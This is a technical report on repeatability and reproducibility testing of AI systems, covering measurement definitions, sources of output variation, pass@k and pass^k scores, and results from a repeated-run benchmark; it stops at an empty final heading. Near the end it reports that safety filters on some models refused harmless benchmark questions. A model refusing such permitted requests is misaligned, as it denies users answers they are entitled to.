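# Repeatability and reproducibility testing for finding input-specific failures and bias in AI systems

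## What repeatability and reproducibility mean for an AI system

Repeatability and reproducibility testing means running an AI system again on an input it has already handled and comparing the results. Testers repeat a run under unchanged conditions to see how consistent the results are. They also repeat it with something altered, such as the wording of a question or the name on a job application, to see what the answer depends on. The purpose is to find inputs on which the system fails and check whether it treats some people worse than others, without mistaking random variation for either. Both terms come from laboratory measurement, where weighing the same sample twice rarely gives exactly the same number. Similarly, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same input because it writes one token (a word or piece of a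 word) at a time and normally picks each token partly at random.

Suppose a tester asks an AI system the same question ten times and gets nine correct answers and one wrong one. If the tester had asked only once, they would most likely have recorded a pass. If they had recorded a failure instead, a colleague trying to confirm it would probably have seen a correct answer. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, the failure rate observed on one prompt after one run can only be 0 or 1. A single run therefore can't show that the system gets the question wrong about one time in ten.

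### The definitions from measurement science

The reference definitions are in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of standard 5725 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Both terms describe precision, the closeness of agreement between independent test results. Repeatability is precision when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the method and the items stay the same but the laboratory, operators and equipment differ. ISO treats repeatability conditions as showing the least variability a method can have and reproducibility conditions as showing the most. Varying only some of the factors gives an amount in between.

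Carrying this over to AI takes a few decisions about what counts as the equipment and what counts as the item.

| In a laboratory | For an AI system | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test item | The input: one prompt, case or image | Identical | Same content; the wording may change |
| Method | Instructions to the system, rules for grading | Same | May change, if the tester says so |
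| Equipment | Model version, settings, software, hardware | Same | May change |
| Operator and place | The testing team | Same | May change |
| Time | Date of the runs | Close together | Days or months apart |

The first row goes beyond ISO's text, which keeps the item identical for both repeatability and reproducibility. Language-model researchers have mostly not followed that rule. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which defines reproducibility as agreement under "different, pre-specified conditions". For these conditions, the researchers varied the instructions on how to reason. They gave three models 608 medical cases, each under five reasoning prompts and 100 times per prompt, producing 912,000 outputs. They measured repeatability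 as agreement among the 100 runs under one prompt, and reproducibility as agreement between the five prompts.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used the same scheme on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. They asked each question 30 times in its original wording, then 30 times in each of five rewordings, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. For GPT-5, reproducibility came out higher than repeatability, which should not happen on ISO's scale. This is probably because the repeatability score compares single answers with each other, while the reproducibility score compares averages of the 30 answers to each rewording, and averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation. The scores do not show that rewording a question makes the model's answers more consistent.

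A reproducibility figure therefore needs a list of conditions. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) likewise tells laboratories that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical. Under *repeatability condition of measurement*, JCGM adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set. The ISO document covers only results on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a concentration. Many AI tests end in pass or fail, so their testers can borrow the vocabulary but need different statistics.

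### Inconsistent use in machine learning

Machine-learning papers use these words differently, so readers should check what a paper means by them before using its numbers. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers into eight concerns. The largest group, about a fifth, deals with how to choose between competing models. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions that found no consensus. It also cites a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

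Some uses of "reproducibility" contradict each other. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) follows the Association for Computing Machinery, which defines it as a different team getting the same result with the original set-up. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) uses the word for agreement among ten identical executions, and *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* rates reproducibility "high" when three repeated runs match. ISO would call both repeatability. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call such agreement replicability and reserve "reproducibility" for the same model applied to new data.

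In this report, repeatability means agreement between results when a test runs again under the same conditions. Reproducibility means agreement between results when conditions change, such as the wording, laboratory, date or hardware.

### An output is one draw from a distribution

A run is one execution of the system on one input, producing one output. The configuration is everything about the system that the tester tries to keep the same between runs: the model version, its settings, the standing instructions it receives, the software that serves it and any tools it can use. The temperature setting controls how randomly the system chooses each token; at zero, it always chooses the most likely one. People who use a commercial model over the internet can see only part of its configuration, so they have to assume that the rest stays the same between runs.

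Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the output of a language model as a distribution, from which any single run is one draw. For tests that end in pass or fail, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, give the idea a simple mathematical form. Let Y equal 1 if a run on a given input fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then

Y ~ Bernoulli(p),

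which is to say that each run is like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "fail" with probability p. This p is the per-input failure probability: the chance that one run on that input fails, for a fixed configuration and a fixed way of grading. Every input has its own p. If the developer updates the model or rewrites its instructions, each p may move.

p has to be estimated from repeated runs. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)^N, so an input with p = 0.1 gets through ten runs without a failure about 35% of the time. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that p is zero when none fail, or that it is 0.1 when one does. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 95%. For one failure in ten runs, the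 exact 95% interval is about 0.3% to 45%. For ten failures in a hundred runs, it narrows to about 5% to 18%. Each question has its own p, so even a thousand runs on one question would not measure p for another.

The coin-toss picture also assumes that the coin stays the same. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that researchers who average over repeated queries treat them as independent draws from one distribution that does not change over time. If the distribution does change, the same model snapshot, settings and prompt can give systematically different scores later. ISO requires short intervals between repeat measurements to guard against this in the laboratory, and the same rule is sensible for AI tests.

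### Consistent and intermittent failures

A failure is consistent when the system gets an input wrong in every run, or nearly every run, and intermittent when it fails in some runs and succeeds in others. An average score does not distinguish them. Take two test sets of ten inputs each, and run every input ten times:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs correct in all ten runs | 9 | 0 |
| Inputs wrong in one run out of ten | 0 | 10 |
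| Inputs wrong in all ten runs | 1 | 0 |
| Correct outputs out of 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both sets score 90%, but the errors are distributed differently. Set A has one input to examine, which gets a wrong answer however often anyone retries it, while set B has no bad input to find. If p really is 0.1 for each input in set B, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%. Doing the same in set A achieves nothing. A single pass through set A always gives nine correct answers out of ten, whereas a single pass through set B gives a perfect score about 35% of the time and eight or fewer correct answers about 26% of the time.

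Real systems make both consistent and inconsistent errors. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journal articles was true or false, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the published finding. In 2025, GPT-5 mini's average score was 80%. The model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and gave mixed answers on the remaining 13% or so. Cicek mentions "several cases where there were five true, five false" in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. The hypotheses the model always got wrong account for 13.9 of the roughly 20 percentage points of wrong answers, or about seven in ten errors.

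The researchers had run the same test in 2024 on the older GPT-3.5, and the comparison is instructive. The share of hypotheses with mixed results fell from about 20% to 13% between the two models. The share wrong all ten times was 13.9% in both years. Going by these totals, the newer model was steadier, and no less often wrong in a way that repetition could not cure. (Ten runs are a coarse sieve, though. An input that fails ten times out of ten could still have a p as low as 69%, on the same 95% standard as before.)

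### The grader is part of the measurement

A grader decides whether an output counts as a failure. It may be a person, a program that compares the output with a stored answer, or another AI model. A grader can give different verdicts on the same output, which can make a stable output look like an intermittent failure. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a model that judged the meaning of outputs changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. Grading one stored output several times shows how much of the variation comes from the grader.

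A grader can also be consistent and wrong. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one author scored 200 responses without seeing the automatic grader's labels and agreed with the grader on 80% of them. Human judgement also varies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that two trained people will label texts differently from the same rulebook, and that one person repeating the task a year later would probably change some labels. In the ChatGPT study, Cicek and colleagues used the published finding as the grader, and they acknowledge that a hypothesis supported by a published study is not guaranteed to be true. So p is always the probability of failing according to a particular grader, and a test report that doesn't identify the grader is missing part of the test's configuration.

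### Two meanings of bias, and why a repeatable system can have either

In measurement, bias means systematic error, which is the difference between the true value and the average result a method would give over very many measurements. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high is biased in this sense. In law and in ordinary speech, bias means an unjustified difference in how groups of people are treated. According to ISO, the statistical term caused "certain philosophical objections" among doctors and lawyers, so its standard added the word "trueness" to let people talk about the absence of systematic error instead.

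Either kind of bias can occur without the other. ChatGPT was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the published studies had not supported, which shows a strong lean towards answering "true". This systematic error disadvantages no group of people. A hiring system that ranks the same CV lower under a woman's name than under a man's is biased in the second sense, even if nobody could say what the CV's true rank should be. Both kinds are present when a systematic error falls mainly on one group. The draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled medical devices defines AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results systematically, and its examples include a device that performs differently for patients under-represented in the training data. From here on, "systematic error" means the first kind and "bias" means the second.

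Repeatability does not protect against either. ISO notes that precision depends only on random errors and has no relation to the true value. A program that answered "true" to every hypothesis would be perfectly repeatable but wrong about every unsupported hypothesis on every run. In tests of real models, Shyr and colleagues found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy, although those models are now old. These errors can also affect whatever people build on the outputs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a stable but systematically wrong measure gives a statistical result that is "consistent yet wrong across runs".

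Repeatable results can also be biased. A lending model that refuses every applicant from one district will do so on each run, so a tester who checks only whether the runs agree will find no problem. Finding a systematic error requires a correct answer for comparison, while finding this bias requires a second application, identical except for the district, and enough runs of both to distinguish a real difference from the variation between runs of the same application.

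## Why an unchanged input gets different outputs

The most common reason the same prompt gets different responses is the deliberate use of randomness in choosing tokens. With many models, testers can switch this off by setting the temperature to zero. Some variation usually remains even then, because of rounding in the arithmetic, the way servers handle many users' requests at once, and system changes the tester can't see.

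### Random choice of tokens

Before each draw, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

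Lowering T widens the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token wins more often. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token scoring 2 | Token scoring 1 | Token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. At other temperatures, the draws depend on a random seed, a starting number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed and scores give the same tokens.

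Not every model offers these controls. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users. The study therefore had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. About 96% of the test cases were valid in each run, but the number of valid ones changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

### Variation at temperature zero

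*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether turning the randomness off makes a model's outputs repeatable. Five models did eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between two scores calculated from the same ten runs. One score counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the other only if every run did. People sometimes misquote this gap as a difference between two runs. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the scores were 75% and 3%. That model gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 7% of the questions, while GPT-4o did so on 99.6% of the questions in a navigation task. The models are old now, and the program that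 extracted their answers relied on many hard-coded rules, so some of the measured variation may come from changes in how responses were laid out.

When the researchers ran the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, on their own graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most language models) without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared. This suggested that it had come from the way companies serve models.

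### Rounding, and what other users have to do with it

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times.
- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

Language models often run in a format called BF16, which is about this coarse, and they add up a great many numbers for each token. But rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a machine that always added the numbers in the same order would make the same error every time.

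*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. It disputes a popular explanation for why the order of addition changes, which is that a GPU does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. It quotes this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and argues that the operations a language model needs to produce text normally don't add results this way.

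The company attributes the differences to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this is faster. To keep the chip busy, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the numbers for the same prompt can be added in a different order, and rounded differently, at noon and at midnight. Nothing from the other users' prompts gets into the response.

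Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

To fix this, the company rewrote the arithmetic so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, called batch-invariant inference, all 1,000 responses were identical. It is slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the best batch-invariant version. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a larger slowdown in SGLang, a widely used serving program. A server handling 11 requests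 produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode and about 415 when just one of the requests needed a repeatable response.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has since shrunk a good deal. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps most of the fast arithmetic and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs. Testers who run a model on their own machines therefore now have little reason to forgo repeatability for the sake of speed. Those who reach a model over the internet have to take whatever mode the provider uses.

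### From one token to a different answer

At temperature zero, a rounding error changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up, while on another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore writes "know" on the first set-up and "have" on the second. Every later token depends on all the tokens before it, so the rest of the output can differ too.

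Gond and colleagues traced how quickly the texts separate. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, then ran them again on a busy server, and compared the responses token by token. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched exactly. After the first mismatch, most responses had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. This is a strict comparison, since one extra word shifts everything after it, and two texts can differ throughout and still agree. (Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City.)

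How often does the final answer change? Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load and with the standard software:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7%, 94.0% | 94.6%, 94.9% |

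Most of the changes were harmless, and the average score barely moved, but 33 problems (2.5% of the set) got a different answer because of how busy the server was. A tester looking for input-specific failures would see some of them appear and disappear even though the prompt, model and temperature stayed the same.

Long responses are more likely to vary because they contain more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers, accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, equivalent to less than three answers. On 500 other problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, but over 90% of the responses differed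 somewhere between set-ups. When the researchers switched from BF16 to FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, that share fell to 2.2%. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they also built a version that stores the model in BF16 and calculates in FP32.

Mixture-of-experts designs probably make the problem worse. In these models, a router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only the top few. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can swap one for the other, and the token then goes through a different calculation. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed the same texts through a training program and a serving program running the same model. About 10% of routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens were sent to a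 different expert at least once. Two runs on a single server should differ less, because they use the same program. In the table above, Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 70B is not, which fits the pattern, although the two differ in many other ways.

### Changes the tester cannot see

A hosted model can also change between runs. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Providers may alter a model to fix a safety problem or swap in a compressed version to save money, often without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers get.

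Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to detect changes in hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 models and recorded the probabilities of the first token. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts. They flagged 9 likely changes among 14 models hosted by Fireworks and 11 among 71 hosted by Chutes. The method also detects new hardware or serving software, so a flagged change doesn't prove that the model itself changed. It also requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for most hosted models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses ordinary responses instead.

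The full prompt can change even when the user's text doesn't, because many services add hidden instructions before that text, often including today's date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date, changing only the date in those instructions, day by day through 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. Two neighbouring days would usually differ by less, since these are the extremes of a whole year. But in a direct comparison on one model, the date caused slightly more variation in accuracy than batch size, number format or type of GPU. No date was reliably better than another.

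AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have more ways to vary. Even when an agent gets the same instructions in each run, it may work from different text, because a search may return different pages, a website may be down, or an earlier step may have written something different to a file. To measure the agent's repeatability separately from changes on the web, testers can save the pages and tool results from one run and supply them again in the next, for as long as the agent makes the same requests.

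The last source of variation is the grader. If it is a language model, the causes above apply to it too, which helps explain how the model judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* could change its verdicts at temperature zero. A simple program is more consistent, but it can still mark harmless variation in wording as failure. For example, a program that looks for "The answer is B" may mark "B is the answer" as wrong.

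### The same data, analysed 480 times

In longer tasks, small choices can lead to different conclusions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander had six models write code to analyse 12 years of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate and test whether it was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each model ten times with every combination of two instruction styles and four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

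The estimated relationship was positive in some attempts and negative in others. In most attempts, as in a human analyst's work, it was not statistically significant, but a few gave results that could have led a researcher to report a significant relationship. Identical settings could give different estimates even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which the researchers trace to early decisions about the data, such as how to sort tied records and whether to keep those with no department named. The instructions left these decisions open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst often would, so the variation partly reflects an ambiguous task. The results also come from only one task on one dataset.

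One failure in the study was repeatable. When Gemini Flash 3 received its instructions one step at a time, every attempt stopped at the second step because the code mishandled a file path. Every attempt ran to the end when the model received all the instructions at once.

### What a fixed seed or temperature shows and hides

Replaying a run exactly helps developers find the cause of a failure, because they can change one thing and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. Exact replay is possible even above temperature zero. Using Detent, Xin and colleagues replayed 512 responses from each of three models at temperature 1, and every one matched exactly, even when the other requests in the batch were different. Atil and colleagues found that fixing the seed on an ordinary server gives a much weaker guarantee of repeatability.

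Replaying a run with a fixed seed still samples the system's output distribution only once. If the system fails on an input one time in ten, a tester who picks a single seed will probably get a success. Every repeat with that seed will then give the same success, and the tester won't see the intermittent failure.

Testing at temperature zero can also mislead because it changes the output distribution. Suppose a response depends on one token, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time at temperature 1. A test at temperature zero would find no errors, even though users served at temperature 1 get a wrong answer 40% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, the test would find a consistent failure where users see an intermittent one. Temperature zero also isn't always available. GPT-5-mini, one of the models in Cui and Alexander's study, runs only at temperature 1.

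A test meant to predict what users will experience should use the same settings that users get, with a new seed for each run. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a non-zero temperature and reporting the average and spread. For testers who can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32. Bias testers who choose temperature zero still need to measure how often decisions change when the input stays the same.

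## Measuring how consistently a system handles each input

When a tester runs each input several times, the simplest score is pass@1, the share of runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on the same input succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can check an answer and ask again. An airline whose chatbot decides on refunds with nobody checking needs a high pass^k, because every customer's run has to work.

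Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 for models that write code, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for customer-service agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers on agents still report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If the runs are independent and an input has failure probability p, then pass@k is 1 − p^k and pass^k is (1 − p)^k. The tester doesn't know p, only that c of the n runs were correct. The usual solution is to imagine drawing k of the n recorded runs at random and count the possible draws. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these draws, C(c, k) contain only correct runs and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimates are

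pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a system gets an input right in five runs out of six. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. All 15 include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The other possible results with six runs are:

| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
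|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler but overestimates pass^4 on average. For five correct runs out of six, it gives 48%. If an input's true success rate is five in six, its true pass^4 is also 48%, but the simpler method averages 57% over repeated sets of six runs. The counting method averages exactly 48%.

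For any one input, though, the counting method is very rough. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives exact formulas for how much both estimates vary. In the example just given, the pass^4 estimate has a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, since six runs can only produce the values in the table. Even six correct runs out of six don't rule out a rare failure. The scores become useful when testers average them over many inputs.

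Together, the two scores separate consistent failures from intermittent ones. Both test sets described earlier averaged 90%. Set A, in which one input always failed, scores 90% on both pass@4 and pass^4. Set B, in which every input failed once in ten runs, scores 100% on pass@4 and 60% on pass^4. A pass@k below 100% points to inputs that the system rarely or never gets right, while a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k points to inputs with mixed results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports pass@3 scores for coding agents that are two to three times their pass^3 scores.

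Both formulas assume that one run has no effect on the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent books the last seat on a flight in its first run, the second run is a different task, so testers have to reset everything between runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that runs can also share hidden conditions. Suppose a system always succeeds when its server is quiet and succeeds 80% of the time when it is busy, and both states are equally common. The chance that four runs all succeed is about 66% if they happen at unrelated times and about 70% if they happen in one sitting.

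### Adding variants of the input

A system can get an input right in every run and still fail on a slightly different version of it. To find these failures, testers write close variants of the input and run each several times, which tests reproducibility as well as repeatability.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one score. This benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) from Google DeepMind has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' pass^4 scores, which gives the probability that 16 runs, four on each prompt, all succeed. The score is very sensitive to single errors. If a model gets three prompts right in all six runs and the fourth right in only five, that one mistake in 24 runs lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

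The variants change more than the wording. In one family, the seed shows a sentence in coloured letters, and the model must name the colour of the second letter in every word. In a variant, the picture is of a neon sign and the question is about the third letter of each word. The skill is the same, but the picture, question and answer all change. In ISO's terms these are different test items, so a failure on one variant may mean that the model reacted to an unimportant detail or that the variant is harder.

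### How the researchers built and ran the exam

The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four runs. The seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They chose the variants in a similar way, with two more models. The exam therefore consists of questions already known to cause failures, and its failure rates don't apply to everyday questions. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers finished writing the prompts.

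The selection also makes older models look worse than they would on neutral questions. GPT-5.5 passed all 16 runs on 51.7% of families and GPT-6.2 Astra on 92.4%, but the prompts were selected to make a panel of models fail, and GPT-5.5 was on that panel. Some of the difference is real progress, but the exam can't show how much.

To check that the questions were easy for people, the researchers gave each seed to four people, who worked with pen and paper or a plain notepad, without calculators or web searches. They kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, then removed another 115 families that had ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers or similar faults. People answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

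Twelve of the 18 models beat the human score on single runs, although people answered only the seed questions, once each, and none of the variants. If their errors were spread evenly, people would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The results show that leading models make some mistakes most people wouldn't, but not that people are more consistent.

Each model answered each prompt six times, for 58,752 runs in all, using the provider's default settings and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. The review didn't cover the answers marked right, so it provides little evidence of how often the grader marked a wrong answer right.

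### Results, and why the failures must be concentrated

These are the results for six of the 18 models, which come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The last column is pass@1 to the 16th power, the family score to expect if every run on every prompt had the same chance of failing.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 runs in a family succeed | Expected if errors were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
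| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on families. The gap is wider on families because the family score requires 16 successes in a row, which magnifies any difference between models. All six models still score much higher on families than they would if their errors were spread evenly across inputs, so their failures must be concentrated on particular inputs. This helps anyone trying to find and fix them.

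The published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra imply that nearly all of its failures were consistent. The model failed 2.2% of its runs, or about 73, which is close to the total if 12 prompts had failed six times each. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so only two to four prompts could have had mixed results.

Most of the other models had more intermittent failures. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it got wrong in only some runs.

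Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Their evidence is that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds in nearly every family. But even a model that could solve only one of the four prompts would meet this standard. The pass@4 for single prompts is a better guide. By that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solved about 11 of the 544 prompts, and it may well lack the ability to solve them.

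Giving a model more time to reason can remove intermittent failures without fixing the consistent ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, but its pass^4 was only 90.7% at the lowest. Going by these scores, it gave mixed results on roughly 40 to 60 prompts at that setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, improved on both scores with more reasoning, and Gemini 4 Neon improved on neither.

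### Which prompts fail

Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of their four prompts. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in that family. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts had been unrelated.

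Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In 122 of the families, at least two models had failed runs, and in 83 of those families a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 runs failed on that variant, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three prompts combined.

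If 15 models from three companies all fail a prompt, there must be something unusual about it. It may contain a detail that current models handle badly, or its reference answer may be wrong. Both cause the same failure on every run, so a person has to look at the prompt to tell them apart. In this case reviewers had checked the family and found the wording clear and the answer correct. The seeds were no more likely than the variants to be the troublesome prompt, so testing only the seeds would have missed most of the troublesome prompts.

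Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gave the same label in 84% of cases and attributed nearly the same share to vision. Images appear in 58% of the exam's prompts, but this explains only part of the result. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

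Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low lowered its family score by 42 points on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 3 points on vision. People showed the opposite pattern of difficulty and did best on the vision questions.

Some failed runs contained no answer. In about 3% of failed runs, a safety filter or the model's provider blocked the response, and all of these refusals came from Anthropic's models. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of its runs, but this lowered its family score by 4.4 points, because one refusal can make a whole family count as failed. Another 2% of failed runs hit the limit on output length. Counting all these refused and cut-off runs as correct would only swap three pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. The researchers count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless and a model should answer them. That is reasonable from a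 user's point of view, but testers should still report refusals separately, since fixing an overcautious filter takes different work from teaching a model to count.

### Free-text answers

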